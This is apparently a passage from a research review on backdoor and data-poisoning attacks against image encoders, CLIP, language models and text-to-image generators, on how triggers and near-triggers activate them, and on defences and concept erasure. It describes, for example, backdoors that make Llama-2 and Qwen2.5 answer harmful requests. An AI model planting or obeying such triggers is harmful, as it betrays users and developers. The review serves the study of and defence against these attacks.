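An image's original content can also interfere with a backdoor. A classifier may still label a photo of a panda as a panda after a patch is added, because the panda remains recognizable. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to suppress that content.

Let $u$ be the embedding of a reference picture from the target class, with length 1, and $v$ the embedding of an unrelated picture that contains the trigger. An attacker who controlled the training could add the loss $1-\cos(v,u)$ to the ordinary contrastive loss. To analyse it, Chen and colleagues split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it:

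$$v=\alpha u+v_\perp,\qquad \cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

Training can raise the cosine with $u$ by increasing $\alpha$ or by shrinking $v_\perp$. For example, if $u$ = (1, 0, 0), a triggered panda at (3, 4, 0) and a triggered truck at (3, 0, 4) have cosines of 0.6 with $u$ and 0.36 with each other. Shrinking each 4 to 1 raises these cosines to 0.95 and 0.90, which makes the panda and the truck almost indistinguishable. If $v$ also has length 1, then $\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2=1$, so increasing $\alpha$ also shrinks $v_\perp$. Alignment and compression are then the same change, although Chen and colleagues treat them as two objectives.

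The practical version needs no control over training. It combines a reference picture and a triggered picture in one image, so random cropping sometimes pairs a crop of one with a crop of the other. Most tests on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, used about 650 such images, or 0.5% of the training data.

The attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with the training method MoCo v2, compared with 55.1% for the best earlier attack of this kind. With three other training methods, its success rate was between 64.8% and 97.1%. Attacks that control the training had success rates of about 94% to 98%.

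Clean accuracy with MoCo v2 was 68.3%, and between 67.6% and 68.4% for the other attacks compared. Because this average covers 100 classes, it reflects damage to a few of them more clearly than an average over 1,000 would. If accuracy on ten classes near the target fell by half, the overall drop of about 3.4 points would be noticeable, but a loss of 5 points on each would not be.

### Lorikeets and other birds

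Chen and Zhu tested whether Noisy Alignment also affects clean images of neighbouring classes. They used the attack's default setup, a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, with lorikeets as the target. After putting the clean and poisoned encoders in the same coordinates with Procrustes alignment, they measured the drift between them for lorikeets, other birds and unrelated controls.

The birds drifted slightly more than the lorikeets, and both drifted more than the controls. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the birds formed a broad cloud in the clean encoder and a narrow line pointing toward the lorikeets in the poisoned one. Chen and Zhu report these results only as plots, without average drift scores or significance tests.

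They think the result fits their account of the text encoder, in which a target barely moves while the embeddings around it shift. In their view, Noisy Alignment pulls the poisoned images towards the target and suppresses everything at right angles to it, which concentrates the distortion near the target.

That explanation leaves out how the compression spreads to clean birds. The loss suppresses $v_\perp$ only for images that contain the trigger, and the bird images in the test didn't contain it. Shared weights might transfer the compression, and the overlap that Li and colleagues found makes this plausible. Repulsion explains this plot less well, because it would push birds away from triggered images that lie near the lorikeets.

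Switching to another training method could help separate the two. SimSiam has no repulsion between different pictures, and Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded more often on it than on MoCo v2. If birds also moved towards lorikeets in a poisoned SimSiam encoder, repulsion couldn't be the cause.

Some of the drift may have nothing to do with the attack. Noisy Alignment poisons an encoder's initial training, so the clean and poisoned encoders presumably come from separate runs. Embeddings would also differ between two clean runs, possibly by more for some classes than for others. Lorikeets are brightly coloured, so their embeddings may differ less between runs than those of birds that are harder to tell apart. That alone could make other birds drift more than lorikeets. Comparing two clean encoders trained with different random seeds would control for this.

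Chen and Zhu fitted the rotation on unrelated controls, so the controls may also look more stable than they are. This is less likely to explain the difference between birds and lorikeets, because neither group was used to fit the rotation.

The narrow line is the most striking part of the result, but the plot has only two axes, and the bird embeddings could be spread widely in the other directions of the 512-number space. The share of their variance along the main direction would be a better measure, especially if compared with the same share for a second clean encoder.

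A real collapse should also make it harder for a classifier to tell bird species apart. Overall accuracy was nearly unchanged in Chen and colleagues' tests, which is evidence against a severe collapse across many classes but doesn't rule out a mild one, or a severe one that affects very few species. The lorikeet test also covers just one target. Repeating it with a vacuum cleaner as the target would show whether the birds' embeddings stay in place when the target is unrelated to them.

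### Concepts in CLIP's attention heads

Hu, Liao and colleagues (*C² ATTACK*, 2025) looked for changes inside CLIP's image encoder before designing an attack triggered by a concept. They fine-tuned two classifiers built on CLIP ViT-L/14 to recognise the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They trained one on clean data and the other on data poisoned with BadNet, a simple attack that turns a few pixels black or white.

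The network processes an image through attention heads, many of which work side by side in each layer. An algorithm called TEXTSPAN describes what each head responds to by matching it with words, in this case the labels of another image collection. Hu and colleagues list the top five labels for each of four heads. Counting the labels that two lists have in common gives:

| Head | Clean training, with and without the trigger | Poisoned training, with and without the trigger | No trigger, clean and poisoned training |
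|---|---|---|---|
| layer 20, head 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| layer 22, head 8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| layer 23, head 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| layer 23, head 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| all four | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 17 and 6. The black or white pixels change most of the labels in the poisoned classifier, as the attacker who planted the backdoor intended, but barely change them in the cleanly trained one.

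The last column is more relevant to spread because it compares the two classifiers on images without the trigger. Seven of the 20 labels differ, so poisoned training may have altered how these heads process ordinary images. But two clean training runs could also produce different labels, especially when the fifth and sixth candidates are nearly tied. Hu and colleagues didn't include a second clean run.

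They also say that the changes concentrate in deeper layers. The table offers little support for this, since all four heads are in the network's last four layers and one in the final layer kept all five labels when the trigger appeared. Labels such as "bathrooms", "minibike" and "polka dots" are odd for a network that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles, so they may be only rough names for directions in the embedding space. Because TEXTSPAN describes each head across a whole set of images, it can't show whether pictures of the target's neighbours changed more than others.

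### What repairs restore

A common way to repair a poisoned encoder is to fine-tune it on clean data. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, found that fine-tuning with the ordinary CLIP loss isn't enough to remove a backdoor. They planted backdoors with the target "banana" by poisoning 1,500 of 3 million captioned images, then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 clean pairs. For the BadNet trigger, the attack success rate fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly correct the model's response to it.

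CleanCLIP adds a second contrastive loss that pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself, and each caption towards an altered copy of itself, without matching images to captions. Bansal and colleagues reason that this weakens the false connection between the trigger in the images and "banana" in the captions. The attack's success rate fell to 10.5%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. When they used the new loss alone, the success rate fell to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 13.1% because the encoders no longer matched images to captions as well.

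They compared the embeddings of 500 clean images with the embeddings of the same images after blending a trigger into the whole picture. The distance between the two embeddings of an image is $2-2\cos$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity, so 0 means that the trigger has no effect.

| Image encoder | Distance between clean and triggered image | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| never poisoned | 0.40 | 0.80 |
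| poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| poisoned, then training on labelled images | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Both repairs move a triggered image's embedding most of the way back to that of its clean version. The distance between the two doesn't show whether the clean embedding is still where it was before the attack. If poisoning had shifted the embeddings of all lemon pictures, and CleanCLIP had returned the triggered ones to those shifted positions, the distance would be just as small. Detecting such a shift requires comparing the clean images' embeddings with those from an encoder that was never poisoned, as the drift score does.

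Bansal and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for classes related to bananas, although ImageNet includes lemons, oranges and pineapples. Its validation set has 50 pictures per class, so ten kinds of fruit would give 500 pictures and a random error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a sizeable drop. The test would only require breaking down the results of the original, poisoned and repaired models by class, with no new training.

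CleanCLIP could repair some neighbouring concepts by accident, since its clean pairs include ordinary pictures of many things, but it would have few examples near the target. One attack in the paper used 1,500 images with "banana" in the caption. If these were all the images with such captions in the collection, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about 50 of them.

The later repairs described in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) also target the trigger or the poisoned data. RoCLIP matches images with similar captions from a random pool, SafeCLIP separates safe training data from risky data, and CleanerCLIP alters captions during fine-tuning to break the connection between trigger and target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mention no tests of neighbours in their summary.

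Their own method, CLIPGuard, leaves the encoder unchanged. It covers small regions of an image one at a time, checks whether covering each one shifts the embedding unusually far, and paints over any that seem to contain a trigger. They report attack success rates as low as 1.05% and accuracy on clean images of up to 86.34%. This may be the only option for someone who uses CLIP through an online service and can't retrain it. But if the poison has shifted the embeddings of clean bird pictures, removing a patch from other pictures won't correct those embeddings.

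## Whether words close to the trigger also set off the backdoor

Words similar to the trigger can also set off a backdoor, so people may activate it by accident with words the attacker never chose. If the trigger is "discussing OpenAI", then "talking about OpenAI" has the same meaning, while "disgusting OpenAI" only looks similar. A backdoor might respond to one of these phrases and not the other, so researchers have to test meaning and spelling separately. A separate question is whether a trigger works better when its meaning is related to the target, as "tobacco" is to pictures of smoking.

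### Parts of a trigger

The usual measure of accidental activation is the false triggered rate, from *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021). It is the attack success rate on inputs that contain only part of the trigger, so it covers missing words but not synonyms. The paper studied text classifiers with backdoors, some of them triggered by a whole sentence. A film reviewer is unlikely to type a long trigger sentence by chance, but may well type part of it, such as "I have watched this movie last weekend", and the paper found that such parts often set off the backdoor.

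Li, Han and colleagues (2026) also test partial triggers in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They planted backdoors that make two language models answer harmful requests, then replaced each trigger with one of ten pieces of it, cut out by syllables or number of characters. For "BadMagic", the pieces included "Magic", "BadM" and "gic". Many of the pieces also worked. The researchers conclude that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form, which sounds like a broader claim, but they tested no synonyms.

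| Model | Trigger | Success with the full trigger | Average for ten pieces | Range for the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | BadMagic | 70% | 43% | 32–66% |
| Llama-2 | Discussing OpenAI | 66% | 55% | 36–70% |
| Llama-2 | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 53% | 30–70% |
| Qwen2.5 | BadMagic | 50% | 28% | 6–48% |
| Qwen2.5 | Discussing OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 22–44% |
| Qwen2.5 | Current year: 2024 | 58% | 37% | 20–60% |

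Each success rate comes from 50 harmful requests and has a random error of up to 7 percentage points, so a piece that scored slightly higher than the full trigger probably isn't better.

In Llama-2, no piece scored below 30%, not even "Cur" or "Dis". These pieces may set off the backdoor, or the model may now answer about a third of harmful requests whatever comes with them. The second possibility is serious because all 50 harmful requests that Li and colleagues used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, so the training included no examples of refusing such requests without it. Testing an unrelated word or a request with no trigger would help settle this, but the comparison of triggers includes neither.

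The evidence is better for "BadMagic" in Qwen2.5. "gic" worked only 6% of the time, so the model doesn't answer every harmful request, and the 48% success rate of "BadM" must come from the backdoor. The number of letters a piece shares with the trigger is a poor guide to whether it works. "adMagic" keeps seven of the eight letters but worked only 16% of the time. In Llama-2, "adMagic" did better than "BadM", but the gap was small enough to be chance.

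### Look-alike letters and tokens

*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result for letters that look the same. The paper describes backdoors in models that generate both text and images one token at a time. Some of the attacks used a Greek omicron in place of the Latin "o" as the trigger. With the omicron, the target appeared in 40% to 81% of the pictures, depending on the model and the target, compared with at most 3.2% with the ordinary letter.

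Clean captions are full of the Latin "o", so the models had many examples to learn the difference from. The Cyrillic "о" is rare in captions, so we can't tell from this result whether it would set off a backdoor planted with the Greek letter.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for traces of triggers in a model's weights. The main experiments used small language models that answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with the trigger, the models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how much the fine-tuning had changed the early layers' response to it, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A token from the trigger ranked first in all 14 of the ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted.

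Tokens that resemble the trigger, such as the capitalized "Protocol" when the trigger contained "protocol", also scored highly. For some models trained with their early layers frozen, the scan for "Pelican dossier" picked out "hawk" or "folder" instead. "Folder" was in the training data, but "hawk" seems to have scored highly because a hawk, like a pelican, is a bird, as one would expect if related words share weights.

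However, a high score doesn't mean that a word sets off the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the scan had found a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work. Khilar writes that variants close to a trigger would "plausibly" work too, but doesn't test this.

### Paraphrases

An attacker can also make a backdoor respond to a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. One of the backdoors responds to descriptions of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words them. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, it went off for all 100 paraphrases kept out of training. Across five triggers, the success rate was at least 99% in both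 models.

Chen and colleagues trained their backdoor on a range of wordings, so this result doesn't imply that ordinary backdoors respond to paraphrases. When they used only a few wordings, success on new paraphrases was low or unstable. A trigger learned from a single string may therefore not work when the same thing is worded differently.

New wordings of the trigger can set off a backdoor because prompts with similar embeddings also have similar keys and values in cross-attention. But we can't infer from this how far a prompt can be from the trigger before the backdoor stops working.

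To test whether words close to the trigger also set off the backdoor, Chen and colleagues changed or removed parts of the trigger's meaning. They wrote 100 prompts of each kind and used CLIP to measure the prompts' similarity to the full trigger.

| Prompt | SD v1.5: similarity | SD v1.5: false triggering | SDXL: similarity | SDXL: false triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject missing | 0.66 | 7.0% | 0.91 | 37.8% |
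| action missing | 0.76 | 14.5% | 0.93 | 13.4% |
| object missing | 0.72 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0% |
| scene missing | 0.73 | 17.8% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| two parts missing | 0.72 | 0% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| three parts missing | 0.50 | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |
| close in meaning | 0.68 | 6.2% | 0.91 | 8.0% |
| unrelated | 0.19 | 0% | 0.78 | 0% |

Prompts more similar to the trigger tended to set off the backdoor more often. Across the eight kinds of prompt, the rank correlation between similarity and how often the backdoor was set off is about 0.66 in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.83 in SDXL. But the relationship is uneven. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, prompts without the scene and prompts without two parts are almost equally similar to the trigger, yet the first kind set off the backdoor 17.8% of the time and the second 0%.

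Some of the paraphrases that always set off the backdoor had a CLIP similarity of only about 0.65, lower than most of the incomplete prompts, which usually didn't set it off. So whether a prompt sets off this backdoor depends not on CLIP similarity alone but also on which prompts were used in training as triggers and which as clean examples.

### How clean examples narrow a trigger

Suppose a model gives each two-word phrase a score of $az+bp$, where $z$ is how strongly the first word resembles "Zenith" and $p$ is how strongly the second resembles "protocol". The backdoor goes off when the score is above 0.5. If $a$ and $b$ start at zero and training only has to give "Zenith protocol" a score of 1, both end up at 0.5. A phrase with just one of the two words then scores 0.5, which is exactly the threshold.

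If we now add "Nadir protocol" and "Zenith phase" as clean examples that should score 0, and assume for simplicity that the new word in each contributes 0, the best fit by squared error is $a=b=1/3$.

| Phrase | $z$ | $p$ | Score without clean examples | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith protocol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Nadir protocol | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Zenith phase | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
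| Zenith procedure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The clean examples push the partial triggers well below the threshold, but "Zenith procedure" still sets off the backdoor. Preventing this would require a clean example of that phrase or a similar one, and a steeper change in the weights, just as the linear encoder needed to move "dog" without moving "puppy". A backdoor with a low false triggered rate may therefore still respond to synonyms.

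Yang and colleagues used this kind of training to stop partial triggers from working. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes how they added examples that contain all but one of the trigger words and keep their original labels. The model then has to respond to the combination of words rather than to any one of them.

Khilar trained the small language models with similar decoys, which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. The decoys for "Zenith protocol" included "Nadir protocol" and "Zenith phase". Others were closer to synonyms, such as "Parchment charter" for the trigger "Vellum charter". The triggers worked on essentially every test prompt, and the models answered about 87% of prompts without the trigger correctly. Khilar doesn't report how often the decoys themselves set off the backdoor, so we can't tell whether the models had learned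 to distinguish "Parchment" from "Vellum".

Khilar tested partial triggers in another experiment, which was meant to try out a defence. Deleting one token of the trigger from each prompt cut the success rate from 100% to an average of 5% across six triggers. The highest remaining rate was 23%, for "Violet ledger" without "ledger". The 5% average is far below the averages of 28% to 55% for the trigger pieces that Li and colleagues tested. The decoys may be the reason, but the models, tasks and triggers also differ.

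Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same attack with and without clean examples that contained only part of the trigger. With these examples, false triggering fell from 77.8% to 3.0% in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and from 80.9% to 5.7% in SDXL, while new paraphrases of the trigger still activated the backdoor every time.

The prompts in this comparison were fragments of the kind used in training. The newly written prompts in the table above are a harder test, and some kinds set off the backdoor much more often, up to 37.8% of the time in SDXL. The protection therefore carries over only partly to incomplete prompts that weren't in the training. Giving the clean fragments more weight didn't always help and could weaken the backdoor. For example, success on paraphrases fell to 73% at one setting in SDXL.

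The proportion of clean examples also matters. Braun and colleagues trained a model called LIQUID for a fixed number of steps with different shares of poisoned data. Increasing the share from 1% to 10% raised the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 86.4%. With fewer clean examples to counter the poison, the model also produced the target for 5.7% of prompts without the trigger, up from none.

### Triggers related to their target

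Braun and colleagues ran one test of whether it matters if the trigger is related to the target, and found no clear difference. They planted the same backdoor in LIQUID with five different trigger words. The target was a picture of smoking followed by text with the attacker's link, and they counted an attack as successful only if both appeared.

| Trigger | Relation to smoking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
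| tobacco | high | 66.8% |
| rebel | medium | 65.4% |
| cool | original choice | 65.1% |
| break | low | 62.6% |
| pillow | unrelated | 66.2% |

With 1,000 test prompts, each rate has a random error of about 1.5 percentage points. Even if all five triggers worked equally well, random error would typically produce a gap of about 3.5 points between the best and the worst, and the actual gap is 4.2. Higher rates were also possible, since the omicron trigger produced smoking in 81% of LIQUID's pictures when the attack involved only images.

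The test covers just one model and one target, and it compares the triggers only after training has finished. It therefore wouldn't show whether a related word needs less training or fewer poisoned examples to reach the same rate.

None of the five backdoors went off on ordinary prompts without the trigger. But few ordinary prompts are likely to contain a word such as "cushion", so we can't tell from this whether "cushion" would set off a backdoor planted with "pillow".

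### Measuring activation against distance

A better test would measure how the activation rate changes as words get further from the trigger. If the rate falls smoothly with distance $d$, a curve such as

$$P(d)=b+\frac{m-b}{1+e^{(d-r)/w}}$$

could describe it. Here $m$ is the rate very close to the trigger, and $b$ is the background rate for unrelated words. The distance $r$ is where the rate has fallen halfway from $m$ to $b$, and $w$ is larger when the fall is more gradual. The doubt about Llama-2 is a doubt about $b$, which is why such a test needs prompts with unrelated words and prompts with no trigger at all.

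The distances should come from the clean model, as in other tests for spread. Meaning and spelling need separate curves, with "talking about OpenAI" on the first and "disgusting OpenAI" on the second. The substitutes should also be far from the target in meaning, because prompts close to the target can change even without a trigger, as the black-and-white prompts did.

Each point on the curve needs many different substitute words, since Li and colleagues found large differences even between pieces of the same trigger. Each point also needs many prompts, because if the true rate is 5%, the random error is about 3 percentage points with 50 prompts and 0.7 with 1,000. Repeating the test on several separately trained models, with and without near-misses as clean training examples, would show how much of the curve's shape comes from the model and how much from the attacker's choice of training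 data.

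## What concept erasure shows about edits meant to stay local

An edit to one concept can spread to related concepts even when the developer has no malicious intent and is trying to avoid it. In concept erasure, a developer edits an image generator so that it no longer produces one concept, such as a living artist's style or a celebrity's face, and wants everything else to stay the same. Researchers know exactly which concept the edit targets, so they can test many related concepts, and they find damage among them.

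A common approach trains the denoiser to treat the erased concept $c_e$ as the original denoiser treats a replacement $c_t$, often an empty prompt. It minimises

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_t)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_\theta(c_n)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ are the original and the edited denoiser's guesses at the noise. The second term keeps the response to a neutral concept $c_n$ unchanged. The first term resembles poison that pairs "dog" with pictures of cats, except that the replacement is usually less specific than a cat.

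### Erasing one concept at a time

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), Bui, Vu and colleagues measured how erasing one concept affects others. Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has an anchor, such as the English springer (a breed of spaniel), and four related concepts. To find the concepts related to the springer, they generated 500 springer images with Stable Diffusion and counted how often each other class was among an image classifier's ten best guesses. The Clumber spaniel appeared 315 times and the Border collie 39 times.

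They then erased one concept at a time, had the edited generator draw 500 pictures of every concept, and computed

$$\Delta(c_e,c_j)=G_0(c_j)-G_{c_e}(c_j)$$

Here $G_0(c_j)$ is the share of the original generator's pictures of $c_j$ for which $c_j$ is among the classifier's top five predictions, and $G_{c_e}(c_j)$ is the same share after erasing $c_e$. Drawing each $\Delta$ as an arrow from $c_e$ to $c_j$ gives a graph of which erasures harm which concepts.

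After Bui and colleagues erased "English springer" by replacing it with an empty prompt, the classifier recognised no springers in the pictures generated for "English springer". Pictures of the other dogs also got much worse, while most concepts in the other groups hardly changed. The pattern was the same when they erased other concepts and when they used a newer version of Stable Diffusion. They call this locality, and it matches Nightshade's results for concepts at different distances from the poisoned one.

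Pictures of two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse whatever Bui and colleagues erased, even "Taylor Swift" or "Van Gogh". They call these concepts abnormal and point out that the original generator already drew them badly. The classifier recognised only about 60% to 80% of the original pictures of them, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In the newer version, the abnormal concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

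These exceptions may be signs of a weak effect on everything else. If an edit shifts all concepts slightly, those already close to failing will fail, while a school bus can shift just as far and still be recognisable. Bui and colleagues did detect weak effects on distant concepts with measures such as the classifier's confidence, so the damage is concentrated on related concepts but not confined to them.

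### Why the effect can differ between directions

The graph is also asymmetric, so erasing A may harm B more than erasing B harms A. For example, erasing the springer harms the oboe, but erasing the oboe should barely affect the springer, since the two are unrelated.

Bui and colleagues use a coloured matrix to show the asymmetry for pairs within a group, without a significance test. With 500 pictures per concept and about 90% of them recognised, random error alone would typically make the two directions differ by 2 or 3 percentage points, so only larger gaps are informative.

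A symmetric distance or cosine similarity can't by itself predict an asymmetric effect. The distance from dog to puppy equals the distance from puppy to dog, so any rule based only on distance must predict the same damage in both directions.

The formula behind some erasure methods shows where the asymmetry can come from. These methods edit a cross-attention matrix $W$ directly. If $a$ and $t$ are the text embeddings of the erased concept and its replacement, the new matrix $W'$ minimises

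$$\|W'a-Wt\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|^2$$

where the second term keeps the edit small. Solving this shows that the matrix's output for any other embedding $b$ changes by

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2+\lambda}\;W(t-a)$$

Erasing $a$ can affect $b$ more or less than erasing $b$ affects $a$, even though the dot product is the same. Suppose $a$ has length 2, $b$ has length 1, their cosine is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is negligible. The dot product is then 1.6. Erasing $a$ gives $b$ 1.6/4 = 0.4 times the change intended for $a$, while erasing $b$ gives $a$ 1.6/1 = 1.6 times the change intended for $b$. The effects can also differ because the replacement is farther from one concept than from the other, or because one concept is closer to failing and the same change damages it more.

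Gradient descent allows the same asymmetry. The overlap between two inputs is the same in both directions, but their error signals can differ, so shared weights could explain asymmetric damage.

### Wine glasses disappear and cars survive

Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and checked how often the edited generators still drew concepts that they were supposed to preserve. The rate fell from about 92% to about 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 60% with the other five. The edited generators failed more often on concepts whose text embeddings were closer to that of the erased concept, and on prompts that differed from it by only a few attributes. For example, erasing "cup" with any of four methods cut the rate for cups from about 92% to 10% or less, but also cut the rate for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 48%.

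These averages are hard to reconcile with locality. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", the concepts to preserve included 78 other objects, from giraffes to toothbrushes, in many sizes, colours and materials. If an erasure completely ruined ten of these objects and left the rest alone, the average would fall by about 12 points. The averages actually fell by 25 to 39 points, so the damage must have reached many unrelated objects. Prompts such as "a small blue rubber cake" may be fragile in the same way as the oboe, although the unedited generator drew most of them correctly.

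Bui and colleagues also found broad damage when they erased all 25 NetFive concepts at once with ESD, which fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from a concept. Recognition of 25 similar concepts, such as the Chihuahua and the cello, fell from 98% to 61% on average. For 50 more general concepts, including fish and fruit, it fell from 96% to 78%. The drop was about twice as large for the similar concepts, but the damage was no longer confined to them. Overlapping neighbourhoods may explain part of this, as they may when many poisoning attacks target one generator.

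Even among similar concepts, the effect of erasure varied widely. The classifier still recognised 94% of the pictures of animals related to the erased dogs, but only 33% of the pictures of other musical instruments.

An edit can also fail to spread where a developer wants it to. Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants cars and bicycles to disappear too, but Saha and colleagues found that they remained. For prompts naming particular vehicles, CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures after the edit, compared with 96% before. The corresponding rates stayed above 75% for nine of the 11 broad categories and were between 57% and 66% for the other two, kitchen and indoor objects.

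The damage therefore doesn't follow how people categorize things. "Cup" and "wine glass" may rely on many of the same parts of the generator, while "car" and "vehicle" may overlap less because few people would caption a photo of a car "vehicle". Edited language models also often fail to update facts that logically follow from an edit.

### Similar, related and paired concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, present EraseBench, a benchmark that groups neighbours by how they relate to the erased concept. After erasing "cat", for example, they test tigers, which look similar. After erasing Van Gogh, they test artists such as Cézanne, and after erasing "sun", they test paired concepts such as the moon. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept in the prompt.

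| Method | Erased objects | Visually similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 85% | 69% | 89% |
| UCE | 42% | 83% | 61% | 86% |
| ESD | 25% | 66% | 40% | 71% |
| MACE | 16% | 66% | 49% | 71% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9% | 64% | 27% | 65% |
| Receler | 8% | 65% | 23% | 58% |

Another group, labelled "subset-superset", includes close relatives of the erased concept, such as guppies and koi when "goldfish" is erased. Recognition fell from 92% to 67% with MACE, 60% with AdvUnlearn and 37% with Receler.

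UCE does the least harm but also removes the least, since CLIP still recognised the erased object in 42% of the pictures. The damage to paired concepts suggests that edits can spread between concepts that are associated, as well as between those that look alike. The sun and the moon, for example, often appear in the same captions. However, the comparison includes no unrelated concepts as controls, so part of the loss could be general damage.

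The small loss measured for UCE on similar objects also doesn't reflect image quality. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with UCE, an automatic score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 88 to 72. They also showed 11 people pairs of pictures of concepts that the edit should have left unchanged, with one picture from the original generator and the other from the UCE-edited version. The participants tended to prefer the quality of the original generator's pictures and found them less distorted.

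The measured damage varies widely between studies of the same method. UCE lowered scores for similar objects by about 2 points in EraseBench, but lowered those for preserved concepts by 25 points in Saha and colleagues' test. When Bui and colleagues used UCE to erase five concepts at once, scores for the five remaining classes fell by 48 points, even though the classes were as different as golf balls and churches. All three groups used Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the method's settings, the number of erased concepts and the choice of preserved ones probably matter a great deal.

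*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) includes a control that EraseBench's main comparison lacks, a set of random concepts. It tested five erasure methods on a benchmark of 206 concepts. For each erased concept, it compared the five most similar concepts according to ChatGPT with 10 or 15 random ones, usually from the same domain. Most methods preserved the similar concepts less well than the random ones. It also reviewed nine papers that introduced erasure methods and found that none had tested similar concepts.

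### The choice of replacement

In the formula for editing a cross-attention matrix, the change to every other concept is proportional to $W(t-a)$, so a replacement close to the erased concept should reduce the spread.

Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each erased concept. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but hardly erased the target. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Among the replacements that erased the target effectively, a close but distinct concept, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", preserved other concepts best. The broader term "dog" harmed other breeds. Amara and colleagues likewise found that redirecting "Van Gogh" to "Post-Impressionism" didn't reliably protect other artists.

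The classifier's results may make the advantage of a close replacement look larger than it is. If the edit made setters look more like Clumber spaniels, "English setter" could still be among the classifier's top five predictions, and the damage wouldn't show up in the results.

Bui and colleagues built these findings into a method called AGE, which searches for a suitable replacement during training and is designed to keep the response to it unchanged. When they erased five classes at once, AGE kept the recognition rate for the other five at 96%, compared with 98% before the edit and 50% to 80% with five other methods. AGE erased the unwanted classes about as well as most of the other methods.

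A replacement can be too close to the concept being erased, however. When AGE used a list of lookalikes, such as "chapel" for "church", it preserved other concepts slightly better than with a list of ImageNet classes, but the rate of successful erasure fell from 93% to 42%.

### What the edit explicitly preserves

Many methods also let the developer list concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues found that adding tigers and panthers to this list while erasing "cat" improved pictures of similar animals, although some distortions remained. Adding houses, elephants and boats didn't prevent the distortions. This matches Wu and colleagues' meme experiment, where only clean pictures of a similar concept gave protection. But as Amara and colleagues added more animals similar to cats, cats began to reappear.

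Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, automate the choice of which concepts to preserve. Their method, FADE, generates images of each candidate concept, averages their embeddings and selects the concepts most similar to the erased one. During training, it penalises any change in the denoiser's response to the selected concepts. They report at least 12% better retention than earlier methods. But for closely related classes, such as dog breeds, they measure retention on neighbours chosen by the same procedure, so the result doesn't show what happens to other neighbours.

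Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, attribute much of the damage to visual structure that concepts share. They build on methods that leave the weights unchanged and, during generation, remove the part of each cross-attention value that points in the erased concept's direction. With the earlier vectors for dog, (1, 0, 0), and puppy, (0.8, 0.6, 0), removing the dog direction turns puppy into (0, 0.6, 0), which has lost everything it shared with dog.

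Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, uses a few retained concepts to correct the direction being erased. A simplified version takes the part of dog at right angles to puppy, which points along (0.6, −0.8, 0), and removes only that direction from each vector. Puppy then stays the same, and dog becomes (0.64, 0.48, 0), a shortened version of puppy. But hound, at (0.8, −0.6, 0), shrinks from length 1 to 0.28, whereas removing the whole dog direction would have left it at 0.6.

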